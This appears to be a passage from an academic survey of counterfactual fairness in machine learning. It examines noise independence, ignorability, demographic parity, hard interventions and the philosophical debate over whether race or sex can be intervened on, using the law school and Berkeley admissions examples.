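Kilbertus and colleagues studied correlated noise on the law school data. They built a predictor from residuals as if $U_G$ and $U_L$ were independent, then generated a twin for each student from a second model in which the two have correlation p. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for student and twin. Unfairness jumps as p moves away from 0, rises slowly as p goes from about 0.1 to 0.9, and then climbs faster again. They suspect that the jump comes from a slightly wrong model and the final climb from numerical instability.

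But in their rival model the noise has the same distribution for every race. The derivation above implies that a flexible enough regression on enough data would show no unfairness at any p. The slow rise may therefore also come from the fitting, which used polynomials of limited degree and penalised large coefficients. At every p, the unfairness was lower than that of two ordinary predictors trained on the raw features. However, Kilbertus and colleagues scored those two differently, by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's.

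### Effects along particular routes

Correlated noise does matter for path-specific standards, which count only some of the routes from A to the prediction as unfair. The standard example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men but tended to apply to more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues suggest that one might accept a difference that arises from the applicants' own choice of course and object only to a direct effect of gender on admission.

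Suppose a law school accepts the effect of race on the LSAT score that runs through college grades and wants to remove only the direct effect. It then needs the score the applicant would have had as a white woman with her actual average of 3.0. The fitted equation gives 33 + 6.3 = 39.3, while the true one gives 33 + 7.02 = 40.0. Both equations give a total effect of 8.1 points, but the part that runs through grades is 1.8 points in the fitted equation and 1.1 in the true one. If the noise terms may be correlated, we can't determine from the data which split is right. Fawkes and colleagues note that the usual results for calculating path-specific effects require independent noise.

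### Relative exogeneity and ignorability

De Lara and colleagues call A exogenous relative to X if no feature is a direct cause of A and $U_A$ is independent of $U_X$. Relative exogeneity implies joint independence, and both conditions are needed for this. For instance, if the sensitive variable were marital status and income affected who marries, marital status would depend on the noise in income even if the two noise terms were independent.

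Statisticians who study experiments usually state a similar assumption in terms of outcomes. Let $X_{A\leftarrow a}$ be the features a person would have if A were a. Ignorability says that

$$X_{A\leftarrow a} \perp A \quad \text{for every } a$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In other words, the features that people would have under A = a have the same distribution in every actual group. A randomised trial guarantees this, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. Relative exogeneity implies ignorability, since $X_{A\leftarrow a}$ depends only on a and $U_X$. In an additive noise model, ignorability also implies that A is independent of $U_X$, because different noise always produces different features.

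Ignorability makes the distribution of the twins observable:

$$P(X_{A\leftarrow a'} \mid A=a) = P(X_{A\leftarrow a'} \mid A=a') = P(X \mid A=a')$$

The first step is ignorability, and the second holds because setting A to the value it already has changes nothing. So the white twins of the Black students, as a group, have the same scores as the actual white students. In the example where race causes only 5 of the 8.1 points, ignorability fails, and the white twins average 34.4 instead of 37.5.

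As De Lara and colleagues stress, ignorability does not determine which twin belongs to whom. The rival LSAT equation with the reversed sign also satisfies ignorability, but it gives the applicant a twin at 33.9 instead of 41.1. Matching individuals to their twins still requires the causal model.

Ignorability is a strong assumption outside an experiment. Fawkes and colleagues explain that for sex in the law school data, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and their results as a group would have been indistinguishable from those of the women who did apply.

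In their most striking example, a disability halves the hours an applicant can study. Anyone who still applies under those conditions is probably exceptional, and without the disability she would have outperformed most other applicants. But under ignorability, the counterfactual twins of disabled applicants look like ordinary applicants without the disability, so a predictor built on this assumption treats her as average.

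Silva (2024), one of the creators of counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva considers a predictor that rises with the scores an applicant would get both with and without the disability. If the disability never raises a score, this predictor rates a disabled applicant at least as high as a non-disabled one with the same actual score. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The predictor can raise a disabled applicant's rating and still not raise it enough, because the model underestimates how well she would have done without the disability.

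### Demographic parity follows

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution in every group. Under joint independence, any predictor that uses only the residuals has this property, because the residuals are functions of $U_X$ and $U_X$ is independent of A.

De Lara and colleagues prove more generally that, under relative exogeneity, every counterfactually fair predictor computed from X and A satisfies demographic parity. Each person in group a gets the same prediction as their counterfactual twin in group a′, and the twins have the same distribution as the people actually in group a′, so predictions have the same distribution in both groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves a similar result for admissions models without hidden common causes, so a violation of parity in such models is evidence against counterfactual fairness.

 

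*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) also warns that parity can mislead at Berkeley, where the gap in overall admission rates largely reflects which departments men and women applied to.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that if a model has independent noise, gives A no causes and fits the data, then any predictor that is fair according to that model satisfies demographic parity on those data. This holds even if the model's counterfactuals are wrong. They conclude that when ignorability is false, methods that rely on such a model achieve only demographic parity.

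Without independence, neither parity nor equal treatment of true twins implies the other, as the 5-point example shows. The predictor based on fitted residuals satisfies parity but treats the applicant and her true twin differently. A predictor based on the true noise treats them alike, but it violates parity because the true noise averages 3.1 points lower among Black students.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

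Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two standards are practically equivalent. They first prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity, assuming that the latent variables are independent of A. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output to be a latent variable u, and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing A does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in the model they constructed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the equivalence as an established result.

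Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the converse works only because they are free to choose the causal model, and that parity does not guarantee fairness once somebody has specified one. Silva objects that calling a predictor's output a latent variable does not make it a cause of anyone's test score. I find this objection decisive, since counterfactual fairness is supposed to depend on how race actually affects people's records.

 

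Silva also gives a counterexample in which ignorability holds. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be the scores a person would get under A = 0 and A = 1, normally distributed with correlation ρ, and standardise each person's actual score within their own group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

This predictor satisfies parity, since it has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. For a person one standard deviation above their group's average, the prediction is 1. Their twin's prediction is normally distributed with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1 (rank preservation), the twin also gets 1 and the predictor is fair. If ρ = 0.5, the twin's prediction is spread around 0.5, and if ρ = −1, the twin gets −1. No experiment can determine ρ, because we never observe anyone's score under both values of A.

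One of Rosenblatt and Witter's two simple benchmarks uses essentially the same formula. Both benchmarks rescale an ordinary predictor's output within each group. On the law school data and two other datasets, they found that the benchmarks beat three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. But part of the comparison measured parity, which the benchmarks are designed to achieve, and the formula is counterfactually fair only under an assumption like rank preservation.

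Even with additive noise, parity does not generally imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose the noise is symmetric and independent of A, and a school ranks white applicants by their noise and Black applicants by minus their noise. The predictions satisfy parity, but the school favours the strongest white applicants and the weakest Black ones, and almost everyone gets a different prediction from their counterfactual twin. Silva shows that parity does imply counterfactual fairness when X = A + U, all the variables are normal and the predictor is linear, because the only linear predictors that satisfy parity are then functions of U.

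De Lara and colleagues prove a result close to Rosenblatt and Witter's converse but treat it as a danger. For any classifier that satisfies parity, some way of pairing people across groups makes it look counterfactually fair. A company could choose such a pairing to excuse a discriminatory classifier, so De Lara and colleagues argue that practitioners must be able to justify the counterfactual model they use.

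Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity either. A fair predictor may use any variable that A does not affect, and such a variable can still be associated with A. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) argues that this is common with photographs, where the sensitive variable is a visible trait that other attributes can influence. Path-specific standards are another exception, because a predictor that may use the choice of course can satisfy such a standard and still favour men on average.

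In some settings, counterfactual fairness corresponds to a different group standard altogether. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, assume that A shares no causes with the features or the outcome, that A and the outcome do not affect each other, and that no causal effects happen to cancel out. They then match three sources of bias to three standards:

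| Source of bias | Equivalent group standard |
| --- | --- |
| A affects how the outcome is recorded, as when police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| A and the outcome affect who enters the data | Equalized odds: among people with the same outcome, predictions are independent of A |
| A and the features affect who enters the data | Calibration: among people with the same prediction, outcomes are independent of A |

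Silva's standardised score does not contradict the first row, because it uses A precisely to cancel the effect of A on the score.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives a more exact connection between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. It assumes a latent ability V that is independent of A and can be determined from a person's features and group, and it draws fresh noise for the person's counterfactual twin. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity within each level of V. This is stricter than overall parity, which a predictor could satisfy by favouring men among the most able students and women among the least able. If V contains all of the noise in the features, as in an additive noise model, everyone with the same V and A has identical features, so parity within a level of V means that a person and their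 twin receive the same prediction.

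## Hard interventions and the argument from them to independence

Kusner and colleagues assume that the noise of the features is independent of race and sex. Ehyaei and colleagues argue that this independence follows from the intervention on A used to compute a counterfactual, because the intervention cuts A off from its causes and so makes it independent of the noise. But this argument holds only for the model after the intervention, and the training data were generated without it. A modeller therefore still has to worry that family wealth, for example, may differ between racial groups for reasons other than race.

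### Setting a variable and shifting it

A hard intervention, do(A=a), is the second step of Pearl's procedure, in which a constant replaces the equation for A:

$$A = f_A(pa_A, U_A) \quad\text{becomes}\quad A = a$$

All other equations stay as they were, and so does the distribution of their noise. A shift intervention keeps the equation for A and adds an amount δ to the result:

$$A = f_A(pa_A, U_A) + \delta$$

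Suppose the severity of a person's disability, A, depends on their years of heavy labour, L, with $A = 0.1L + U_A$. The hard intervention do(A=0) removes the disability from everyone, whatever work they did. Shifting A by −1 makes everyone one point less disabled, but people with 30 years of heavy labour still average two points more than people with 10.

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, point out that in an additive noise model, the hard intervention do(A=a) is equivalent to setting $f_A$ to zero and $U_A$ to a, while a shift adds δ to $U_A$ and leaves $f_A$ unchanged. Setting $U_A$ to a overwrites its value, which is different from learning that the value was a. If $U_A$ and $U_X$ are dependent, learning the value of $U_A$ changes what we should expect $U_X$ to be, but overwriting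 $U_A$ gives us no information about $U_X$.

For a single person, a hard intervention and a shift can produce the same twin, even though only the hard intervention cuts the arrows into A. If a worker has A = 4, setting her A to 0 and shifting it by −4 both leave her with A = 0 and the same noise in every other equation, so all her other features are the same in both cases. The interventions differ only across people, because disability still depends on heavy labour after the shift but not after the hard intervention.

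Shifts make little sense for race or sex, since adding 1 to a code of 1 gives a group that doesn't exist. The additive equation also rarely suits a binary A that has causes. Suppose A is 0 or 1 and $A = f_A(C) + U_A$, with $U_A$ independent of a cause C that is also 0 or 1. If $f_A(0)$ and $f_A(1)$ differ, $U_A$ can have only one value, so C must determine A completely. The equation therefore can't represent a cause that only makes A = 1 more likely. This doesn't affect the twins, which depend only on the equations for the features.

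### Intervening is not observing

De Lara and colleagues use three equations to show that setting a variable to a value differs from selecting the people who already have that value:

$$V_1 = U_1, \qquad V_2 = V_1 + U_2, \qquad V_3 = V_1 + V_2 + U_3$$

Let the noise terms be independent and standard normal. Among people with $V_2 = 2$, $V_1$ averages 1, because a high $V_2$ is evidence of a high $V_1$. $V_3$ therefore averages 3. If we instead set $V_2$ to 2 for everyone, $V_1$ still averages 0, and $V_3$ averages 2.

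They also prove that this gap disappears when the sensitive variable satisfies relative exogeneity. Regression on observed data relies on this kind of agreement between intervening and observing.

### The semi-latent space

Ehyaei and colleagues needed to measure how similar two people are in order to train predictors that give similar people similar results. They require the distance between a person and their counterfactual twin to be zero, and small changes in the noise of the non-sensitive features to produce small distances.

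Their 2025 paper shows with an example why ordinary distances fail. Let G be gender, with 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, E education and I income:

$$G = U_G, \qquad E = G + U_E, \qquad I = G + 2E + U_I$$

Gender is a fair coin flip, and $U_E$ and $U_I$, which stand for talent, are standard normal. The distance between two people is the sum of their differences in education and income, and two people are similar if this distance is below 0.1.

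A man with education E = 1 and income I = 1 has noise terms $U_E = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $U_I = 1 - 1 - 2 = -2$. Raising his education by 0.05 raises his income by 0.1, so the total distance is 0.15 and, under this measure, he is no longer similar to himself with slightly more talent. His female twin has education 0 and income −2, at a distance of 1 + 3 = 4.

The remedy is to describe each person by their observed gender and the noise terms of their other features. Ehyaei and colleagues introduced these coordinates in 2023 and called them the semi-latent space, because one part is observed and the other is latent.

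| Person | Gender, education, income | Distance from the man | Semi-latent coordinates | Distance, ignoring gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man | (M, 1, 1) | 0 | (M, 0, −2) | 0 |
| The man with more talent | (M, 1.05, 1.1) | 0.15 | (M, 0.05, −2) | 0.05 |
| His female twin | (F, 0, −2) | 4 | (F, 0, −2) | 0 |

The map g from features to these coordinates leaves A alone and subtracts the fitted function from everything else:

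$$g(a, x) = (a, u_X), \qquad u_i = x_i - f_i(pa_i)$$

To go back, start from A and add each noise term to its function in causal order. The twin is then

$$g^{-1}(a', u_X)$$

This is the twin formula for additive noise in compact form. We replace the first coordinate, keep the rest and translate back into features.

Using the noise of A as well, and so working with noise terms only, can fail when A has a cause, because counterfactuals can lie outside the range of the original model. *Causal Fair Metric* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) gives an example. Let $V_1$ be −1 or 1, let $V_2 = V_1 U_2$ with $U_2$ equal to 0 or 1, and let $V_2$ be the sensitive variable. The model can produce only four kinds of people: (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). But setting $V_2$ to −1 for the person at (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which no values of the noise can produce.

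Ehyaei and colleagues' solution is a second model in which A has no parents. This parent-free model keeps the equations for the non-sensitive features, but draws A at random from its observed distribution:

$$A = U_A^0, \quad U_A^0 \sim P(A), \qquad X_i = f_i(pa_i) + U_i$$

The model after the hard intervention describes an imaginary population in which sex, race or disability is assigned at random, in the same proportions as in the real population. If A has no causes in the original model, the two models are the same, and the semi-latent space is the space of all the noise terms.

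### The argument, premise by premise

An appendix to the 2025 paper states the argument as a lemma: if the original model has additive and mutually independent noise, then so does the parent-free model. In the proof, Ehyaei and colleagues concede that if A has parents in the original model, it is not independent of the other noise terms there, but they argue that A "can be considered independent from the other variables" because they apply a hard intervention to it. *Causal Fair Metric* likewise attributes the independence of the semi-latent coordinates partly to "the intervention assumption".

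To apply this to data one needs four steps:

1. The intervention do(A=a) cuts every arrow into A.
2. It leaves the other equations and the distribution of $U_X$ alone.
3. So A is independent of $U_X$ in the altered model.
4. So A is independent of $U_X$ in the observed training data.

The lemma needs only the first three. Estimating the equations by regressing features on A alone also requires the fourth, or at least that the noise has the same average in every group.

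The first two steps are true by definition in a structural causal model. That does not settle whether anything one could do to a real person's race or sex would leave the other equations unchanged.

The third step is also true, but it says very little. After do(A=a) everyone has A = a, and a constant is independent of everything. To get independence between groups one has to give different people different values by lottery, as the parent-free model does. In that model, the probability of finding someone in group a with noise u is

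$$P_0(a, u) = P(a)\,P(u)$$

whereas in the observed data it is

$$P(a, u) = P(a)\,P(u \mid a)$$

Both populations have the same proportion of people in each group and the same overall distribution of noise. The populations are identical only if $P(u \mid a) = P(u)$, that is, if A and the noise were independent before the intervention. The fourth step therefore assumes the independence it is supposed to prove.

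The order of operations in a counterfactual supports the same conclusion. We first infer a person's noise from their actual record, then change A. If the noise in LSAT scores averages 3.1 points lower among Black applicants, it also averages 3.1 points lower among their white twins, because the intervention changes race and keeps the noise. Where a shift intervention makes sense, it gives each person the same twin without cutting any arrows.

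The independence of A and $U_X$ never comes from the intervention. If all noise terms are mutually independent and no feature causes A, then A depends only on $U_A$ and is already independent of $U_X$. If a feature does cause A, then A depends on that feature's noise, as acknowledged in the proof of the lemma. If something hidden causes both A and the features, the noise terms are not mutually independent and the lemma does not apply. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, so they are consistent on this point, but the independence depends on that assumption.

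The 2023 experiments by Ehyaei and colleagues can't test the argument from hard interventions to independence either. In all four simulated models they describe, the sensitive variable is a coin flip with no causes, so it is independent of the other noise terms by design.

Most of the construction works without the fourth step, because known equations give the right twins, at distance zero, without requiring independence. Problems arise when the functions in g are unknown and must be estimated.

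### What would justify the step to the data

Relative exogeneity would justify the step from hard interventions to independence. De Lara and colleagues think that this condition almost always holds in fairness problems, because gender, race and age have no observable causes. This reason supports only the requirement that no feature causes the protected attribute A. The condition also requires that A and the features share no hidden causes, and the absence of a recorded cause is no evidence for that. Kusner and colleagues make a similar assumption in passing when they say that one would expect A and the outcome to be unconfounded "for demographic attributes".

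The assumption is more plausible for some attributes than for others. Fawkes and colleagues are willing to treat birth sex in a country's whole population as the result of a large randomised trial, though they call this an approximation. They don't treat race the same way because they find the assumption much less reasonable for it.

Real randomisation would also be enough. Kusner and colleagues compare an intervention to an outside agent who forces a variable to take a value, "as in a randomized experiment". Experimenters intervene before they collect the data, so the data come from the altered model. The Law School Admission Council did not randomise race before it recorded students' test scores, and writing do(A=a) afterwards does not change how those scores arose.

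The third possibility is to measure every common cause of A and the features. A may still be associated with those causes, but it is independent of the remaining noise among people with the same values of them. The modeller can then estimate the equations by including the common causes in the regression.

### A hidden common cause

Let C be 0 or 1 with equal chance. If C = 1, the probability that A = 1 is 0.8, and if C = 0, it is 0.2. Let

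$$X = 2A + 3C + N$$

where N averages zero and is independent of A and C. Nobody recorded C, so the noise of X in the two-variable model is $U_X = 3C + N$.

Half of the population has A = 1. In that group, 80% have C = 1, so X averages 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. In the other group, 20% have C = 1, so X averages 0.6. A regression of X on A therefore gives a slope of 3.8. If we set A for everyone, C stays at its overall average of 0.5, so X averages 3.5 under do(A=1) and 1.5 under do(A=0), a difference of 2.

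| | Observed data | Parent-free model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with C = 1 when A = 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Share with C = 1 when A = 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Average X when A = 1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Average X when A = 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 3.8 | 2 |

A regression on data from the parent-free model would give the right slope, but simulating such data requires the true equation for X, which the regression was supposed to estimate.

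Someone with A = 1, C = 1 and N = 1 has X = 6. Her true twin has A = 0 and the same C and N, so the twin's X is 4. The regression assigns her a residual of 6 − 4.4 = 1.6 and her twin a residual of 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The two residuals differ by 1.8, the gap in average noise between the groups.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning (2021)* also warns, in general terms, that if one ignores hidden confounding, the computed noise may not be independent of A, and a predictor trained on it may not be counterfactually fair. The work therefore addresses confounding through sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much the results would change under different amounts of confounding, rather than by choosing the best-fitting model.

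In the example, a large enough sample could reveal the problem, because the residuals differ in shape between the groups. In the group with A = 1, the part of the residual due to C is usually 0.6 and occasionally −2.4, while in the other group it is usually −0.6 and occasionally 2.4. But suppose C were normally distributed within each group, with the same variance and means of 0.8 and 0.2. The noise would then differ between the groups only by a shift, as in the LSAT example, and no test of the residuals could reveal the problem.

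### When the causes of A are in the data

If somebody does record C, a regression of X on both A and C recovers the true equation. Among people with C = 1, for instance, X averages 5 if A = 1 and 3 if A = 0, a difference of 2. The person with X = 6 and her twin with X = 4 both have a residual of 1.

The semi-latent coordinates are now A, C and N. They are not independent in the data, where A and C match for 80% of people. In the parent-free model, A and C are independent and match for only 50%. This false independence does not distort the twins, because the regression requires only that N be independent of A and C jointly.

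Using the parent-free model to describe groups in the real population leads to errors. For example, the predictor 3C + N is counterfactually fair because neither term is a descendant of A, and in the parent-free model it also satisfies demographic parity. In the real data, however, it averages 2.4 in one group and 0.6 in the other. This difference of 1.8 is the same gap that made the residuals unfair when C was hidden.

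Whether the gap is acceptable depends on what C is. A lender might want to use C if it affects both income and a sensitive variable such as disability, but most people would object if C were a stand-in for race.

### Ancestral closure

A hard intervention on an applicant's race doesn't change her mother's race, so a school could use the mother's race and remain counterfactually fair. Let C be the mother's race and A the applicant's, each coded 1 for white. The predictor 3C + N gives three extra points to most white applicants and few Black ones.

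To prevent this, Kusner and colleagues want the sensitive set to also include the mother's race. A set is ancestrally closed if it contains every ancestor of its members.

When the sensitive set includes both the applicant's race and her mother's, a twin can differ in both. For the applicant with X = 6, changing both from 1 to 0 lowers X by 2 + 3 = 5, so this twin has X = 1. The predictor 3C + N gives the applicant 4 and the twin 1, so it is no longer fair. A predictor that uses only N gives both of them 1.

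Closure also has a statistical benefit. Once C belongs to the sensitive set, no feature outside the set causes anything inside it. If the noise terms are also mutually independent, the whole set is independent of the noise of the remaining features. Fawkes and colleagues show that closure and independent noise together imply ignorability. This validly establishes the independence that the argument from interventions was meant to provide, but it adds variables and assumptions to the original model. It also allows the sensitive variables to depend on one another, whereas the parent-free model makes them independent. For example, drawing the races of mother and child separately would make them match only half the time.

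Authors define closure differently. Kusner and colleagues refer to the ancestors shown in the causal graph, and De Lara and colleagues require only that no feature be a direct cause of A. Fawkes and colleagues also rule out unobserved causes that A shares with other variables. Only this last definition excludes the hidden C of the earlier example. Under the other definitions, a modeller can satisfy closure by leaving the mother's race out of the graph, even though it still affects test scores.

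*Causal Fairness Analysis (2022)* objects that closure is too demanding, since it would require measuring every ancestor of each sensitive variable. The mother's race, for example, depends on the grandmother's, and few datasets go back even one generation. It also objects that closure rules out by assumption any association between A and the features that is not an effect of A. Its example is redlining, the refusal of lenders to serve neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Race may be associated with place and wealth for historical reasons, without an individual's own race being the cause, and a model that rules out such associations can't be used to study them.

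For some attributes, closure would also leave very little to predict with. Sex has no obvious causes to add, but disability has many, including occupation, accidents and poverty. If all of these became sensitive, a lender could not use an applicant's occupation, or any part of their income that depends on it, to predict whether they will repay a loan.

However, the formal definition of counterfactual fairness does not include closure. Kusner and colleagues say only that one should "typically" expect it, although Fawkes and colleagues describe it as an explicit requirement. Silva allows counterfactually fair predictors to use variables that come before A. Under Silva's reading, one can leave occupation off the list of protected attributes and put the mother's race on it. That choice is a judgement about which causes of A are fair to use. It does not establish whether the data contain enough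 of those causes to estimate the equations correctly.

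## Whether race or sex can be the object of an intervention

A hard intervention on A, by definition, leaves all the other equations unchanged. The result describes a real applicant only if something would count as changing her race while the processes that produce grades and test scores work as before. This property is called modularity, meaning that one can change how one variable is determined without changing the equations for the rest.

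Critics who deny that race is modular start from social constructionism, the view that racial categories come from history and social practice, not from biology. A stronger form of this view holds that a person's neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by others are part of what their race is. Suppose that living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of being Black in some city. A causal model might include the equation $N = f(A) + U_N$, where A is race and N is neighbourhood. To use the equation, one sets A and then works out N, but if N helps to define A, setting A already settles something about N. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, compare such a model to one in which an object's colour causes its shade. One can't turn a red ball blue and then test whether this affected its shade, because changing the colour already changes the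 shade.

Researchers can't order people to smoke, but they still estimate the effects of smoking. So the difficulty with intervening on race is not that changing someone's race is impossible in practice.

### What the critics deny

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, denies that one can change a person's race and keep the rest of their past the same. She compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. Clinton's inauguration would have required different voter turnout and other changes to earlier events, so one can't change the inauguration alone. Race, she argues, has shaped a person's life from prenatal care onward, so there is no otherwise identical person of another race.

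This is a strong objection to comparing people who are alike except for race. It applies less to counterfactual fairness, because the twin's grades and scores change along with her race. But the twin must still share the applicant's noise, and the more race has shaped the applicant's life, the harder it is to say what that noise represents.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the protected attribute A is separate from its supposed effects. They imagine a diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass. If the diagram is modular, all Catholics could switch to a Saturday service at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have the same effects on everything else. They find this absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Similarly, they argue that the association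 of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so a model of university admissions can't treat that association as a detachable effect of sex.

Pearl has answered other doubts about modularity by saying that an intervention can be posited mathematically even if no tool exists to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the problem is with the object being intervened on. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, and there is no reason to expect the ion to behave like water.

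They accept that a single Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing Catholicism. Counterfactual fairness likewise changes one applicant at a time, and American racial categories would be the same if one woman had been born white. Their argument is a stronger objection to the parent-free model, which assigns race by lottery to a whole population and leaves every other equation unchanged. If a child's race had nothing to do with the parents' race, schools and employers would probably not treat race as they do now.

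Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, deny that "A = a′" has a definite meaning. Their example is whether a school that rejected Nora, a Latina applicant, would have admitted her if she had not been Latina. If race is a set of inherited physical traits, one can imagine changing them, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider this view scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that if race is a product of unequal power, the concept's purpose is to fight injustice, and one arguably can't vary it apart from that purpose.

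The weakest step in this argument is the last one, from race being socially constructed to counterfactuals about race making no sense. Money is also a social construction, and it makes sense to ask what would have happened to someone who had less of it. The modeller must still explain what changes when Nora's race changes. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not propose banning counterfactuals, but they list ten kinds of question to answer before using them, including whom the designers consulted about what race is.

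### Changing what the employer sees

One reply is to intervene on perceived race. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) defines the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, and dates it to the moment of that perception. Everything that happened earlier can then stay fixed.

CV experiments follow this logic. In the best-known one, which Mossé and colleagues use as their main example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Random assignment made the names independent of everything else on the CVs, so here an intervention does produce independence in the data.

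Kohler-Hausmann objects that the two CVs differ in more than race even when only the names differ. Schools in Black neighbourhoods have suffered from segregation and neglect, so an employer may read the same high school diploma differently under a different name. She accepts the experiments as evidence of discrimination, but on moral grounds, because most people think that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment. The dispute matters in practice because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out, researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with the legal concept of disparate treatment. Their studies could therefore decide whether a discrimination claim succeeds.

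Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perceived race to defend the idea that race can be a cause. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because people do not agree on what they perceive race to be. A more serious problem for counterfactual fairness is that swapping the name on a CV measures a different effect. It corresponds to changing the race entry in the law school applicant's file while leaving her LSAT score at 33, and a predictor that ignores race would pass this test automatically. To produce a twin with a different score by changing perceptions, one would have to change how every teacher had seen her since childhood.

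### Components and abstractions

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can manipulate. They can expose people to a racial cue, as in the CV experiments, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element.

Kohler-Hausmann answers that an element may have its effects only because it belongs to the bundle. A name, for example, signals race because of everything else that race involves. This is a reason to be cautious about large changes, but a small experiment will hardly alter what a name means.

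Suppose a school building a counterfactually fair predictor follows this proposal and replaces race with neighbourhood as the sensitive variable. "Had she grown up elsewhere" is a much clearer supposition than "had she been white". But family income affects both where people live and how they score, so the noise in the scores is unlikely to be independent of neighbourhood, which makes the equations harder to estimate. A predictor that is fair with respect to neighbourhood may also be unfair with respect to the other elements of race.

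Mossé and colleagues give the most developed recent reply. They keep race as a cause but put it in a separate model from the facts that constitute it. They start with the example of a bird that pecks at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Each claim belongs to its own causal model, and a rule called an alignment connects the two models by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Neither model contains both colour and shade, so each can be modular.

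In the same way, an alignment maps a person's appearance, ancestry and social conditions to their race. Changing someone's race then means changing these underlying facts enough that they map to a different race. This is well defined if the alignment is causally consistent, which means that all the ways of making the same change in race have the same effect on the outcome. For the bird, changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing scarlet to turquoise.

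Different ways of changing race are unlikely to have exactly the same effect. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, on a résumé may affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". They allow consistency to be approximate, but leave open whether any plausible definition of race meets even that standard in many settings. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism about Race*, recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causes from data.

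In the law school example, the abstraction reply allows do(race) only under a condition that the usual model omits. The 8.1 points in the toy equation must be roughly the gain from any realistic way of making the applicant white, whether through different ancestry, a different neighbourhood or different schools. If these gains differ, she has several white twins even when the noise is additive. The features must also be effects of race rather than parts of it, which is more plausible for an LSAT score than for the college she attended.

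Others defend modularity as an idealisation that is good enough for a limited purpose. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger makes this case for experiments in which a name serves as an isolated signal of race. Mossé and colleagues find this too optimistic because there is evidence that a name alone can change how people read the rest of an application.

Lawyers have a practical reason to keep the idealisation. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua explain in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* that liability for discrimination typically depends on whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected characteristic. This test does not specify what else to change along with that characteristic. In the US Supreme Court case *Bostock*, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept,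 and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

### Sex at birth and race at birth

The case for an intervention is strongest for birth sex. Rich and poor families have daughters about equally often, so birth sex is close to randomly assigned in a whole population, although it may not be among the people in a particular dataset. The intervention also corresponds to a fairly definite event, in which the same parents had a boy instead of a girl. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies if A stands for the social position of women instead of sex at birth.

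Race is not randomly assigned at birth. Fawkes and colleagues point out in an appendix that it is associated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood, all of which are likely to affect almost anything measured later in life. They ask whether a counterfactual should correct for these differences, and find problems with either answer.

The earlier example, in which race causes 5 of the 8.1 points and the wealth of earlier generations causes the other 3.1, shows why. If race is only a set of inherited traits, it does not include family wealth. The applicant's white twin then scores 38.0, and a regression on race gets this wrong. If race includes family wealth, the twin also comes from a wealthier family and scores 41.1, assuming the average difference in wealth. The regression now gives the right total, but only because the modeller has adopted the account of race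 under which, according to the critics, race is not a separate cause that can be set.

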